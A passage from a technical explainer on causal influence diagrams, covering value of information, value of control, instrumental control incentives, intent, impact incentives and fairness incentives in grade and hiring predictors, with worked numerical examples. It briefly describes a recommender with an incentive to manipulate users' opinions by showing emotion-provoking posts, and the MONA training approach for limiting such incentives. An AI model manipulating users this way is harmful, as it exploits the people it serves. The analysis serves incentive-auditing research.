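The caller can't choose well without knowing the spotter's rule, since a raised flag could mean heads or tails. Solubility excludes such situations. The test for it adds to each decision a parent representing the agent's rule for that decision. The graph is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, for each one, the rules of the earlier decisions are d-separated from the utilities downstream of it, given that decision and its observations. The flag game fails this test because the path rule → flag ← coin → win is open when the caller knows the flag. If the caller also sees the coin, that path closes and the graph is soluble. An agent that never forgets always has a soluble graph, as do some agents that forget.

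With several decisions, pruning removes one arrow at a time, because removing one can make another removable. In the version where the caller sees both the coin and the flag, the spotter's view of the coin at first counts as requisite, since the flag could affect the win through the call. But the flag gives the caller no information beyond what the coin gives, so the arrow from flag to call can be removed. The flag then affects no utility, so the arrow from coin to flag can be removed too. Nilsson and Lauritzen, who published the procedure in 2000, proved that the order of removal doesn't change the final diagram.

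They also proved the criterion sound. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved it complete for chance variables in soluble graphs, meaning that if the arrow from such a variable to a decision remains after the criterion is applied, observing the variable has positive value in some model with that graph. In one of their applications, a person suggests actions to a system, and they used the criterion to show that the suggestions can be worth observing at each step.

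#### Why one set of paths is not enough

The single-decision proof needs one path from the decision to a utility, one open path from the observation to the same utility, and a path from each collider to the decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues call this set of paths a system. With two decisions, the observation can have no value in a model built on one system. A card game based on their example shows how this can happen.

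A spotter sees a fair coin land on 0 or 1, then asks for one of two face-down cards, numbered 0 and 1. Each card has a random 0 or 1 on its face. The caller sees the coin, the requested card's number and its face, then names a card and a face. The question is whether the graph allows the spotter's view of the coin to have positive value.

Copying the single-decision construction would give a point if the caller names the card that matches the coin. The spotter is meant to pass on the coin's number for the caller to repeat, but the caller can see the coin and name the right card whatever the spotter does. The spotter's view of the coin therefore has no value in this model.

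The game can be fixed by awarding a second point if the caller names the correct face for the chosen card, which gives the caller a reason to depend on the spotter's request. A spotter who sees the coin requests the matching card, the caller reports it, and they score 2 points. A spotter who can't see the coin requests the matching card only half the time. In the other half of cases, the caller's best option is to name the card that matches the coin and guess its face, for an expected 1.5 points. Their average is 1.75, so the spotter's view of the coin is worth 0.25 points.

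In larger graphs, the paths that give the later decision its reason may run through further decisions, each of which also needs a reason. Van Merwijk and colleagues arrange these systems of paths in a tree. They duplicate any variable that occurs in several places, so that the systems don't interfere with one another, and then work back from the last decision to the first. A model of the enlarged graph can be translated back into a model of the original graph, in which each variable carries the values of all its copies.

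The theorem does not cover the value of remembering a past decision. Suppose an agent makes two choices and earns 1 if they match. The earlier choice is requisite for the later one because it directly affects the utility. But the agent can plan to choose 0 both times, so it doesn't need to remember the earlier choice. Randomising the earlier choice would make memory useful but would not improve on this plan. The pruning procedure keeps the arrow from the earlier choice to the later one, even though it has no value in any model, so the procedure is incomplete for remembered decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues also leave extending response incentives to several decisions for future work.

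### When the agent has forgotten something important

Remembering a decision can be valuable when that decision carries information the agent no longer has. In the flag game, a caller who sees the flag can earn 1, and one who doesn't earns 0.5. The game has the same graph as an example in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024). The theorem for soluble graphs does not apply to the game, both because the graph is insoluble and because the flag is a decision.

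For insoluble graphs, the most powerful test discussed is the one Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020. It is sound, and it can identify past decisions that are safe to forget. The test relies on the fact that there is always a deterministic optimal policy. Under such a policy, a decision's observations fully determine the decision. A choice made without any observations is therefore known from the start, which is how the test proves that memory is useless in the matching game.

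To prove a set of observations useless for certain decisions, the test first looks for an order of the variables that meets three conditions:

- the rules for those decisions are d-separated from the utility, given the decisions, their remaining observations and everything these imply;
- each remaining observation is d-separated from the earlier decision rules and the earlier observations under test, given the earlier decisions and remaining observations, with everything these imply;
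- each decision comes after its parents and before its descendants.

A further condition requires that the agent does not need the observations being tested. The second condition also covers hidden background variables, which the full statement treats separately.

Carey and colleagues prove that the condition on the utility is necessary in a broad class of graphs. They assume that every decision can affect the utility and that every observation passes the ordinary d-connection test. They also assume that a version of the utility condition fails for every observation, not just the one of interest. Any observation in such a graph is then material in some model. The proof needs this broad assumption for the same reason that the card game needs its second point, which is that there must be a reason for later decisions to pass information along.

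The proof must also ensure that intermediate decisions don't pass on too much information. In another card game, a fair coin determines which of two random face-down cards an assistant sees. The assistant also sees the coin and can send the announcer a single 0 or 1. The announcer must name a card and its face, and earns 1 if the face is correct. An announcer who sees the coin knows which card the message describes and always earns 1. Without the coin, each message can stand for only one of the four combinations of card and face. The pair can then be certain of success in at most two of the four cases and must guess in the others, for an expected utility of 0.75. Seeing the coin therefore raises the announcer's expected utility by 0.25, because the message can't hold both the coin and the card's face. With a larger message, the assistant could send both, and seeing the coin would not help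 the announcer.

Carey and colleagues could not show that the remaining conditions are necessary. In one graph that violates them, the agent could infer the observation's value from the decision's other inputs, so they limited one of these inputs to a single bit and added noise to the other. Removing the observation then lowered the best expected utility from 10.99 to at most 10.95, so the observation was material. This method failed when they added two more decisions to the graph, because the agent could then do just as well without the observation. It could send a bit through one new decision and the same bit combined with the observation's value through the other, then recover the value at a later decision by comparing the two.

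That failure doesn't prove the observation useless in the larger graph, because a different model might still make it material. Lee and Bareinboim's test is incomplete if there is a graph that it cannot prune but in which some observation is useless in every model. No complete criterion for insoluble graphs appears to have been published since. For now, a modeller can rely on the test when it rules an observation out, but an observation that it doesn't rule out may still be useless in every model.

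For a fully specified model, the modeller can instead compute the best expected utility with and without the arrow. A bound that holds for all payoffs is harder to find. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether full information could multiply an agent's payoff by a given factor is NP-complete, even if the agent never forgets, so no known method is fast in every case. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, deciding how much a forgetful agent could gain from perfect memory is even harder.

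## Finding what an optimal agent gains by influencing

An agent that has to guess a coin flip does better if it learns how the coin landed. It would do just as well if it could make the coin land the way it guessed. A causal influence diagram shows which variables the agent would benefit from controlling, and which of those it can affect through its decision.

### The value of setting a coin

An agent that calls the fair coin without seeing it has an expected utility of 0.5. If it could also choose how the coin lands, it could set the coin to heads, call heads and get a utility of 1. The difference, 0.5, is the coin's value of control.

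For any variable X other than the decision, the definition is

```
value of control of X  =  V*(agent chooses its policy and X's function)
                          -  V*(agent chooses only its policy)
```

where V* is the highest attainable expected utility. The new function for X can use only X's parents in the graph and its background variable. The agent can always keep the old function, so the value of control is never negative.

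Choosing a function is more powerful than fixing a value. Suppose the agent has a sensor that reports the hidden coin correctly with probability 0.8. Fixing the sensor at "heads" would make it useless, but a function that copies the coin exactly would raise the agent's expected utility from 0.8 to 1. The sensor's value of control is therefore 0.2. Similarly, Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that Mr Jones might value control over the weather forecast because he wants it to be more accurate.

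In a diagram with one decision, X can have positive value of control if and only if the minimal reduction, which is the diagram without useless information links, has a directed path from X to a utility node. The sensor has such a path through the call. If the agent also sees the coin, the link from the sensor to the call is removed as useless, and controlling the sensor no longer benefits the agent. Ross Shachter showed in 1986 that a variable worth controlling must be an ancestor of a utility node. Everitt and colleagues made this criterion complete by removing the useless links first.

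The soundness proof uses the fact that an agent can always act optimally while ignoring non-requisite observations, whatever function X has. If no path leads from X to a utility once the links from those observations to the decision are removed, giving X a new function can't increase the agent's utility. The completeness proof has two cases. If the path avoids the decision, a suitable model sets X to 0 and has every later variable on the path copy it, so setting X to 1 raises the utility by 1. If the path runs through the decision, the proof reuses the model for response incentives but starts with X at 0, so the agent gains by setting X to 1, which makes its observation informative.

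Value of control does not take into account whether the agent can affect X at all. Controlling the unseen coin is worth 0.5, but the agent has no way to affect it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism using the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it could not cause it. In the diagram of the click-driven recommender, every variable except the decision admits positive value of control, including the opinions the user held before the visit. Value of control is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do with its present abilities, but it is more useful for judging what the agent might do if it acquired new ones.

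### Following the decision through one variable

A narrower concept is needed for what the agent achieves by affecting X. It uses a nested counterfactual, written U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub>, which is the utility that would result if X behaved as though the agent had made a different decision, d. To calculate it:

1. Fix the background conditions and find the decision the agent makes under its policy.
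2. Work out the value X would have taken under d, in the same background conditions.
3. Force X to that value, but let the agent's actual decision affect everything else as usual.
4. Calculate the utility.

One can picture the agent's decision as two copies, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way. The counterfactual changes only the first copy.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if this change alters the expected utility under every optimal policy. More precisely, Carey and colleagues require that, for each optimal policy, there is some possible set of observations and some alternative decision d for which the expected value of U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> differs from that of U. The observations and d can differ between policies.

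For example, an agent's forecast might be one that influences its own outcome. The agent announces heads or tails, and a coin then lands on the announced side with probability 0.9. The agent earns 1 if the coin matches the announcement.

```
[Announcement] ----> (Coin) ----> <Match>
       |                             ^
       `-----------------------------'
```

If the agent announces heads, its expected utility is 0.9. If it still announces heads but the coin behaves as it would have after an announcement of tails, the coin lands heads with probability only 0.1, so the expected utility falls to 0.1. The same happens if heads and tails are swapped. A policy that chooses at random also earns 0.9, and it too loses utility if the coin always behaves as though the announcement had been heads. The utility of every optimal policy therefore depends on the announcement's effect on the coin, so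 there is an instrumental control incentive on the coin.

The ordinary unseen coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent called, so the same procedure leaves the expected utility at 0.5 and there is no instrumental control incentive.

Experiments can determine the counterfactual here, although Carey acknowledges that this is not always possible. The calculation requires only the frequency of heads after each announcement, which an experimenter could measure by making each announcement many times.

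#### The criterion

A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. X may be the utility node itself. The diagram does not need to be pruned first, because pruning removes only arrows into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it.

To prove soundness, there are two cases to check. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision leaves X unchanged. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases, the expected utility stays the same under every policy. The completeness proof uses a path that runs from the decision through X to a utility. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The only optimal decision is then 1, and giving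 X the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility from 1 to 0.

In the recommender's diagram, only the user's influenced opinions and the clicks meet the criterion. The user's original opinions and the system's model of them do not, because the posts can't affect either. Everitt and colleagues suggest one way the incentive to influence opinions could affect the system's behaviour. If it is easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, the system may get more clicks by first showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

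#### Reading the incentive correctly

Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control. This is true of the graphs, since any diagram that admits the incentive also admits positive value of control, but it can fail in a particular model. If the coin always lands on the side the agent announces, the agent already earns 1, so controlling the coin directly would add nothing and the coin has no value of control. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because the agent's utility would fall to 0 if the coin landed as it would have under the other announcement.

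The definition also does not require the agent to benefit from its effect on X. Suppose a factory earns 2 by running but pays a fine of 1 for the smoke this produces. Running is optimal and leaves a profit of 1. If the factory ran but the air stayed as clean as when it was closed, the profit would be 2. The expected utility changes, so smoke has an instrumental control incentive, even though the factory would prefer to avoid it. An engineer who finds the incentive still has to work out which way the agent would like to move the variable.

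Checking one variable at a time can miss an incentive when variables are redundant. Suppose an agent sends a message through two reliable channels and gets a utility of 1 if at least one copy arrives. If one channel behaved as though the agent had sent nothing, the other would still deliver the message, so there is no instrumental control incentive on either channel alone. If both behaved that way, the utility would fall to 0. Carey's version of the definition applies to sets of variables, so it includes the incentive on the pair.

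### Intent

Assigning blame for a particular act requires knowing why the agent chose it over the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal test of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues revised it in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

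In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car anyway.

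An agent can act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes. Each benefit is worth 2 to her, and the donation costs 3. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, she would still donate, because the other two are worth more than the cost. If she were guaranteed two, she would keep her money. An outcome therefore counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good, and that would no longer do so if any outcome were dropped. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intended all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she did not intend that outcome because it belongs to no such set.

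Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define which variables an agent intends to influence, then which outcomes of those variables it intends. Ward and colleagues object to the second step because it can count as intended an outcome that the agent cannot affect. For example, a recommender might earn the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" in her sleep, but not to watch because of the posts it chose. The revised definition considers outcomes in particular background conditions and excludes those that would have occurred whatever the agent did.

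Intent also depends on what the agent believes. For example, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else. Analysing intent therefore requires a model of the agent's beliefs, whereas analysing incentives requires a model of its actual environment.

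#### Adding and subtracting control

Carey distinguishes two ways to test whether an agent chose one policy over a worse one because of its effect on X. The test for additive intent keeps the worse policy but gives X the values it would have had under the chosen policy. The worse policy must then perform at least as well as the chosen one. Additive intent is equivalent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's intention to influence. The test for subtractive intent, which is a new concept, keeps the chosen policy but gives X the values it would have had under the worse policy. The chosen policy must then perform no better than the worse one. As with Alice's donation, either test may need to change a minimal set of variables together.

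The two tests can give different results for a self-influencing forecast. Suppose the coin now lands heads with probability 0.9 after the agent announces heads, but tails with probability only 0.7 after it announces tails. The optimal policy is to announce heads. If the agent announced tails and the coin behaved as it does after a heads announcement, the agent would be right with probability 0.1. This is worse than the 0.9 it gets by announcing heads, so there is no additive intent to influence the coin. If the agent announced heads and the coin behaved as it does after a tails announcement, the agent would be right with probability 0.3. This is worse than the 0.7 it could get by announcing tails, so there is subtractive intent.

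Subtractive intent gives the more sensible answer here, because the agent prefers heads for the announcement's effect on the coin. In the original game, where both announcements work equally well, neither kind of intent is present because neither policy is worse than the other. The instrumental control incentive is present in both games. The factory also has an incentive concerning its smoke but no intent of either kind to produce it. Closing while the smoke remained would earn −1, less than the 1 it earns by running, and running without smoke would earn 2, more than the 0 it earns by closing.

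Despite these differences, both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. If no path runs from the decision through X to a utility, an agent that models the world with that diagram cannot intend to influence X. Ward and colleagues proved the criterion for their definition, and Carey extended it to subtractive intent. Ward and colleagues also devised a behavioural test of intent for language models.

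### Side effects and impact

An agent can change something important without any incentive to use it. Carey and colleagues warn that ruling out an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose a recommender gains clicks by showing posts that make users angry, and those posts also polarise users' opinions. Even if opinions had no effect on clicks, the recommender would choose the same posts as one that benefited from polarisation.

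Carey introduces the impact incentive, which includes such side effects. Its definition requires a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of X, and a threshold. The incentive is present if every optimal policy moves X further than the threshold from its value under the baseline policy, in at least some background conditions. If every optimal policy involves the fire, Bob has an impact incentive on Alice's car relative to a baseline of leaving the garage alone.

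A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision. They may lie on separate paths. If the decision could not affect any utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, so optimality would not require any impact. (Carey's printed definition restricts X to variables that are not descendants of the decision, which contradicts the criterion and is probably a misprint.)

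Carey writes that impact incentives apply to every variable with an instrumental control incentive, as well as to side effects. Any diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also admits an impact incentive on it, but a particular model may have only the first. In the original forecasting game, the coin has an instrumental control incentive. It has no impact incentive, because every policy earns 0.9 and so any baseline policy is already optimal. An auditor who wants to catch both deliberate influence and side effects therefore needs to check for each separately.

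The table brings together the concepts for a diagram with one decision. "Downstream" means reachable from the decision along the arrows.

| Concept | Question about X | Definition | The diagram admits it if and only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality | Does the agent need this observation? | Removing the information link from X lowers the best attainable expected utility | X is d-connected to a downstream utility, given the decision and the other observations |
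| Value of information | Would observing X help? | The best attainable expected utility is higher with an information link from X than without it | X meets the criterion for materiality once it has an information link |
| Response incentive | Does the decision have to depend on X? | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
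| Value of control | Would setting X help? | Choosing X's function raises the best attainable expected utility | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision's effect on X matter for utility? | Under every optimal policy, giving X the value it would have had under some other decision changes the expected utility | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility |
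| Intent | Was the effect on X a reason to prefer this policy to a worse one? | X belongs to a minimal set of variables whose values under one policy would make the worse policy as good (additive) or the chosen policy as bad (subtractive) | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility |
| Impact incentive | Does optimal behaviour move X away from a baseline? | Every optimal policy moves X further than a threshold from its value under a baseline policy | X and at least one utility are downstream |

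### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that has two dials and opens only if both show 9. The agent sets each dial in a separate decision and earns 1 if the lock opens.

```
[First choice] ----> (First dial) -----.

v
(Combination) --------------------> <Open>

^
[Second choice] ---> (Second dial) ----'
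```

If the agent sets the first dial to 9, the second decision has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial, because any number other than 9 keeps the lock shut. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does next, and the incentive disappears. Every optimal policy sets the first dial to 9, so the incentive exists under all optimal policies, but not under all policies.

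To make the definition precise, Carey fixes the agent's rules for all but one decision and checks whether the remaining decision has the incentive. This can be true for every policy, every optimal policy, some optimal policy, or some policy, and each condition implies the next.

A small change to the lock separates the middle two conditions. Suppose the lock also opens whenever the first dial shows 0. One optimal policy sets both dials to 9, which gives the second decision the incentive. Another sets the first dial to 0, after which the second dial no longer matters. The incentive is now present under some optimal policies but not all, so whether an optimal agent has it depends on which policy it learned. If opening the lock with 0 gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, only policies that use 0 would be optimal, and none of them would have the incentive. Some suboptimal policy would still have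 it, which matters for an agent that has not finished training.

The single-decision criteria can still rule incentives out. The modeller picks one decision and treats the others as chance nodes. A chance node can have any function of its parents, including whatever rule the agent might use for that decision. So if a criterion rules out an incentive for every choice of functions, it also does so for every policy for the other decisions, which rules out all four versions. This works for response, instrumental control and impact incentives. For example, the second choice never has an instrumental control incentive on the first dial, because no path runs from that choice to the dial.

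When the criterion does not rule out an incentive, the policy that produces it may not be optimal. In the modified lock that gives a reward of 2 for using 0, the graph still has a path from the second choice through the second dial to the utility, but no optimal policy has the incentive.

*MONA* (2025) applies this approach to an agent that takes a series of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA instead trains each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Under ordinary training, the diagram for an action has paths to utility through the state the action leads to, every later state and every later reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, such paths pass only through the state immediately after the action, the immediate reward and the approval. The theorem in *MONA* states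 that the ordinary agent has the larger set of incentives, but the criterion proves only that its diagram admits them. For the MONA agent, the criterion does rule out incentives on the later states and rewards.

The modeller can also treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, which fixes all its rules at once. Everitt and colleagues note that this loses information about which decision an incentive belongs to, and that it works only when there is a single agent. With several agents, holding the other policies fixed can be misleading because the other agents may adapt. Carey adds that if another agent observes an agent's policy and responds to it, the policies can influence each other along routes that the original graph does not show. The agent could then have an incentive that the single-agent criteria ruled out. But if the modeller knows that the other agents will also choose optimally,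 their behaviour is more predictable, and the modeller may be able to rule out incentives that the single-agent criteria cannot.

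## Testing a predictor for incentives to be unfair

The university that trains a program to predict applicants' grades wants the predictions to be accurate but not affected by race or gender. In a causal influence diagram, the prediction is the decision and accuracy is the utility. Whether rewarding accuracy also rewards unfair treatment depends partly on what counts as unfair. The definition most closely linked to incentives is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness*.

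### Counterfactual fairness and response incentives

A predictor is counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, along with everything the attribute causes, would not change the probability of any prediction about her. For a sensitive attribute A, a prediction D and observations o, the requirement is

```
P(D would be d if A were a' | o, a)  =  P(D = d | o, a)
```

for every prediction d, every alternative value a', and every combination of o and a that can occur.

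The definition compares an applicant with a counterfactual version of herself, not with an applicant of another race who went to the same school. If her race had been different, she might have gone to a different school. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is always fair in this sense if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect. This seems to allow a predictor to use the race of an applicant's mother, which the applicant's own race does not affect. They reply that the mother's race should then count as a sensitive attribute too.

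Everitt and colleagues show that, in a model with one decision, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. An attribute has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in the attribute.

If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy makes the same decision whatever the attribute is. The two probabilities in the definition are then equal, so this policy is fair, which proves one half of the result.

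The other half must deal with randomised policies. For example, a policy could toss a coin and predict a top grade on heads for one race and on tails for the other. Every applicant has a one-half chance of a top-grade prediction whatever her race, so the policy is counterfactually fair. But it still responds to race, because changing an applicant's race after the coin has landed would reverse her prediction.

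The proof therefore starts with any fair optimal policy and removes the randomness. For each set of observations, it lists the predictions that the policy makes with positive probability. All of them must be optimal, since otherwise the policy could do better by dropping a suboptimal one. Fairness, applied to people on both sides of a change in the attribute, means that the change cannot add a prediction to the list or remove one. The new policy always chooses the prediction on the list that comes first in a fixed order of all possible predictions. This policy is optimal and never responds to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

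### The grade predictor

Here is a simplified version of the diagram that Everitt and colleagues use for the university:

```
(Race) ----> (High school) ----> (Grade)
                   :                |
                   v                v
(Gender) - - > [Prediction] ----> <Accuracy>
```

Suppose there are two equally common races and two equally common types of high school, and an applicant's race matches her type of school with probability 0.8. Students from one type of school get the top grade with probability 0.8, and students from the other type with probability 0.3. Gender has no effect on grades. The program sees the applicant's school and gender but not her race, and earns 1 if it correctly predicts whether she will get the top grade.

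Without the student's school as an input, the predictor's best policy is to predict the top grade for everyone, which is right 55 per cent of the time. With the school as an input, its best policy is to predict the top grade only for students from the stronger schools. This is right for 80 per cent of those students and 70 per cent of the rest, or 75 per cent on average.

That policy is the only optimal one, and it makes the prediction depend on race through the school. Race therefore has a response incentive, and the optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to race. The incentive also shows in the graph, where the path race → high school → prediction remains after pruning. Pruning removes the link from gender, which carries no information about the grade. The program could still discriminate by gender, since gender is one of its inputs, but this would not make it more accurate.

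The probabilities alone don't determine how many predictions would change if applicants' race were different. In one possible model, race decides the type of school, except that the result is reversed for a random 20 per cent of applicants. Changing an applicant's race would then always change her school and her prediction. In another, 60 per cent of applicants attend whichever type matches their race, and the rest would attend the same school whatever their race. This also gives a match with probability 0.8, but only 60 per cent of predictions would change. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two rates: the share of negative predictions that would become positive, and the share of positive ones that would become negative. Both rates are 100 per cent in the first model and 60 per cent in the second, so the predictor is unfair in both, but the unfairness affects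 more applicants in the first.

Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the school from the program. No path then leads from race to the prediction, so the incentive to be unfair disappears. In this example, making the program fair this way lowers its accuracy by 0.20 and makes it useless for choosing among applicants, because it makes the same prediction about all of them.

Hiding the school also gives race a value of information, which it lacks while the program sees the school. Once the school is hidden, learning an applicant's race changes her probability of a top grade from 0.55 to either 0.70 or 0.40, so a program that knew race could be right 65 per cent of the time. A postcode that revealed race would be useful for the same reason, and if race influenced where applicants live, the incentive to be unfair would return. An engineer who hides one input therefore needs to check what the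 remaining inputs reveal.

Other methods adjust the predictions after training. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for systems that output a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It makes the scores that determine the set symmetric across changes to the sensitive attribute. On datasets including law students and professional biographies, this substantially reduced the differences between actual and counterfactual sets and increased the average set size only modestly. The method's guarantee assumes an invertible causal model.

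### When hiding the attribute makes things worse

A common precaution, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, is to withhold the sensitive attribute from the predictor. The grade predictor is unfair even though race is not one of its inputs. In other cases, withholding the attribute causes the unfairness.

Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that uses colour alone will overcharge them. If the relationships are linear and the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can subtract the part of the colour preference that is due to race, which leaves only aggressiveness. Changing a driver's race would then change her colour preference and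 the correction by equal amounts, so her predicted risk would stay the same. The diagram admits a response incentive on race, but this particular model has none.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, study this problem at the level of groups. Their measure compares the predictions with the labels, which are the outcomes that the system learns to predict:

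```
introduced total variation  =  |gap between groups in average prediction|
                                -  |gap between groups in average label|
```

If the result is positive, the predictor has introduced unfairness that was not in the labels. For example, suppose the label and the group are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor has one input feature, which is 1 if the label is 1 or the person belongs to group 1. This could be a certificate given to everyone who is qualified and to everyone in group 1. The table shows the predictions that minimise squared error, with and without the group as an additional input.

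| Group | Label | Feature | Prediction from the feature alone | Prediction from the feature and the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The labels average 1/2 in both groups. Without the group as an input, the predictions average 1/3 for group 0 and 2/3 for group 1, so the introduced total variation is 1/3. When the group is an input, the predictions average 1/2 in both groups. The group input matters because the feature is conclusive evidence about the label in group 0 but no evidence in group 1.

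#### The graph and the loss function

For an arbitrary loss function, a graph admits an incentive to introduce total variation if and only if some requisite feature (one that survives pruning) is d-connected to the sensitive attribute without conditioning on any other variable. If no such feature exists, an optimal predictor can rely solely on features that are independent of the sensitive attribute, so its average prediction is the same for every group.

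The condition is stricter for loss functions that are minimised by predicting the expected label given the features. These loss functions, which Ashurst and colleagues call P-admissible, include squared error and cross-entropy. Under them, an incentive also requires the attribute to admit value of information, meaning that it is not already an input and is still d-connected to the loss given the features. If the attribute is already an input, or would add nothing, the predictor's average prediction for each group equals that group's average label. Adding the attribute as an input therefore always removes the incentive under these loss functions.

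Other loss functions can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. In another example, a company predicts who will pass a hiring test from whether applicants studied mathematics or statistics. Mathematicians pass with probability 0.51 and statisticians with probability 0.49. Eighty per cent of the men studied mathematics and 80 per cent of the women studied statistics, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A predictor trained on squared error gives scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and reproduces this gap. Under zero-one loss, which counts only whether each yes-or-no prediction is right, the optimal predictor predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap to 0.6. Rounding the scores of the predictor trained on squared error has the same effect. To keep the gap at 0.012, a company that needs yes-or-no decisions would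 have to accept each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score.

To see how often such incentives arise, Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables. Of 1,000 that met the general condition, 20 per cent had introduced total variation above 0.01 under zero-one loss. Of another 1,000 that met the stricter condition, 16 per cent exceeded that threshold under a P-admissible loss. These rates show that the incentive is not rare in such models, but they are weak evidence about real data, which does not come from random graphs.

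#### Who gains and who loses

Equal averages can still leave some people worse off. In the table, adding the group as an input lowers the score of every qualified member of group 1 from 2/3 to 1/2. Ashurst and colleagues find a smaller effect of this kind in a model of a music course, where the entrance test fails 10 per cent of talented women but no talented men. Giving the predictor each student's gender raises the scores of women who failed the test from 0.10 to 0.14, but slightly lowers those of women who passed, from 0.905 to 0.903.

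Adding the group as an input can also conflict with counterfactual fairness. Suppose group membership causes the feature in the table. Without the group as an input, changing a person's group would affect her prediction only if her label were 0. If the group is added, changing it would affect everyone's prediction. Adding the group therefore equalises the averages but doubles the number of people whose prediction depends on their group.

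The measure also uses the labels as its standard, which makes sense only if the labels are fair. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Because housing is segregated, race affects where people live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would introduce no unfairness on Ashurst's measure, even though it would reproduce all the unfairness in the records.

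Withholding the attribute is therefore a poor default. There is a good case for including it when the labels are trustworthy and the concern is a gap between groups. If the labels result from discrimination, neither including nor withholding it solves the problem.

### Treating some paths as fair

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of a sensitive attribute, including effects that many people would accept. The standard example is the alleged sex bias in graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in 1975. They counted a direct effect of gender on admission as unfair, but not an effect through the applicant's choice of department.

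Suppose one department admits 60 per cent of its applicants and another admits 20 per cent, both regardless of gender. If three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. A path-specific effect measures how admission changes when gender changes along selected paths and keeps its baseline value along all others. The effect along the direct path from gender to admission is zero, and the path through the department accounts for the whole 20-percentage-point gap.

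The diagram cannot settle whether the path through the department is fair, because that is a moral question. For example, someone might object that the university gives fewer places to the departments that women prefer. Similarly, the grade predictor is acceptable if the university considers the path from race through school to the prediction fair. Otherwise, the university must hide the school from the predictor or change the objective.

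Ashurst and colleagues show that a path can be fair in the training data but unfair in the system trained on it. In their example, a company trains a program to imitate human reviewers who score job applicants. The reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, but they unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. The program's only input is the degree. If 80 per cent of mathematicians are men and 80 per cent of statisticians are women, the scores that minimise squared error are 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics.

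Gender had no effect on the reviewers' scores through the degree, but it changes the program's scores by 0.72 points through that path, so the degree has become a proxy for gender. Introduced total variation does not detect this, because the total gap between men and women has fallen from 2 points to 0.72. Ashurst and colleagues therefore define a path-specific introduced effect, which is the size of the effect on the predictions along the chosen paths minus the size of the effect on the labels along those paths. A diagram admits an incentive for such an effect if and only if one of the chosen paths leads from the attribute to the prediction through a requisite feature. Ashurst and colleagues also warn that blocking only the unfair paths during training may shift the effect onto a path that the designers considered fair.

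### Testing the objective instead of the predictor

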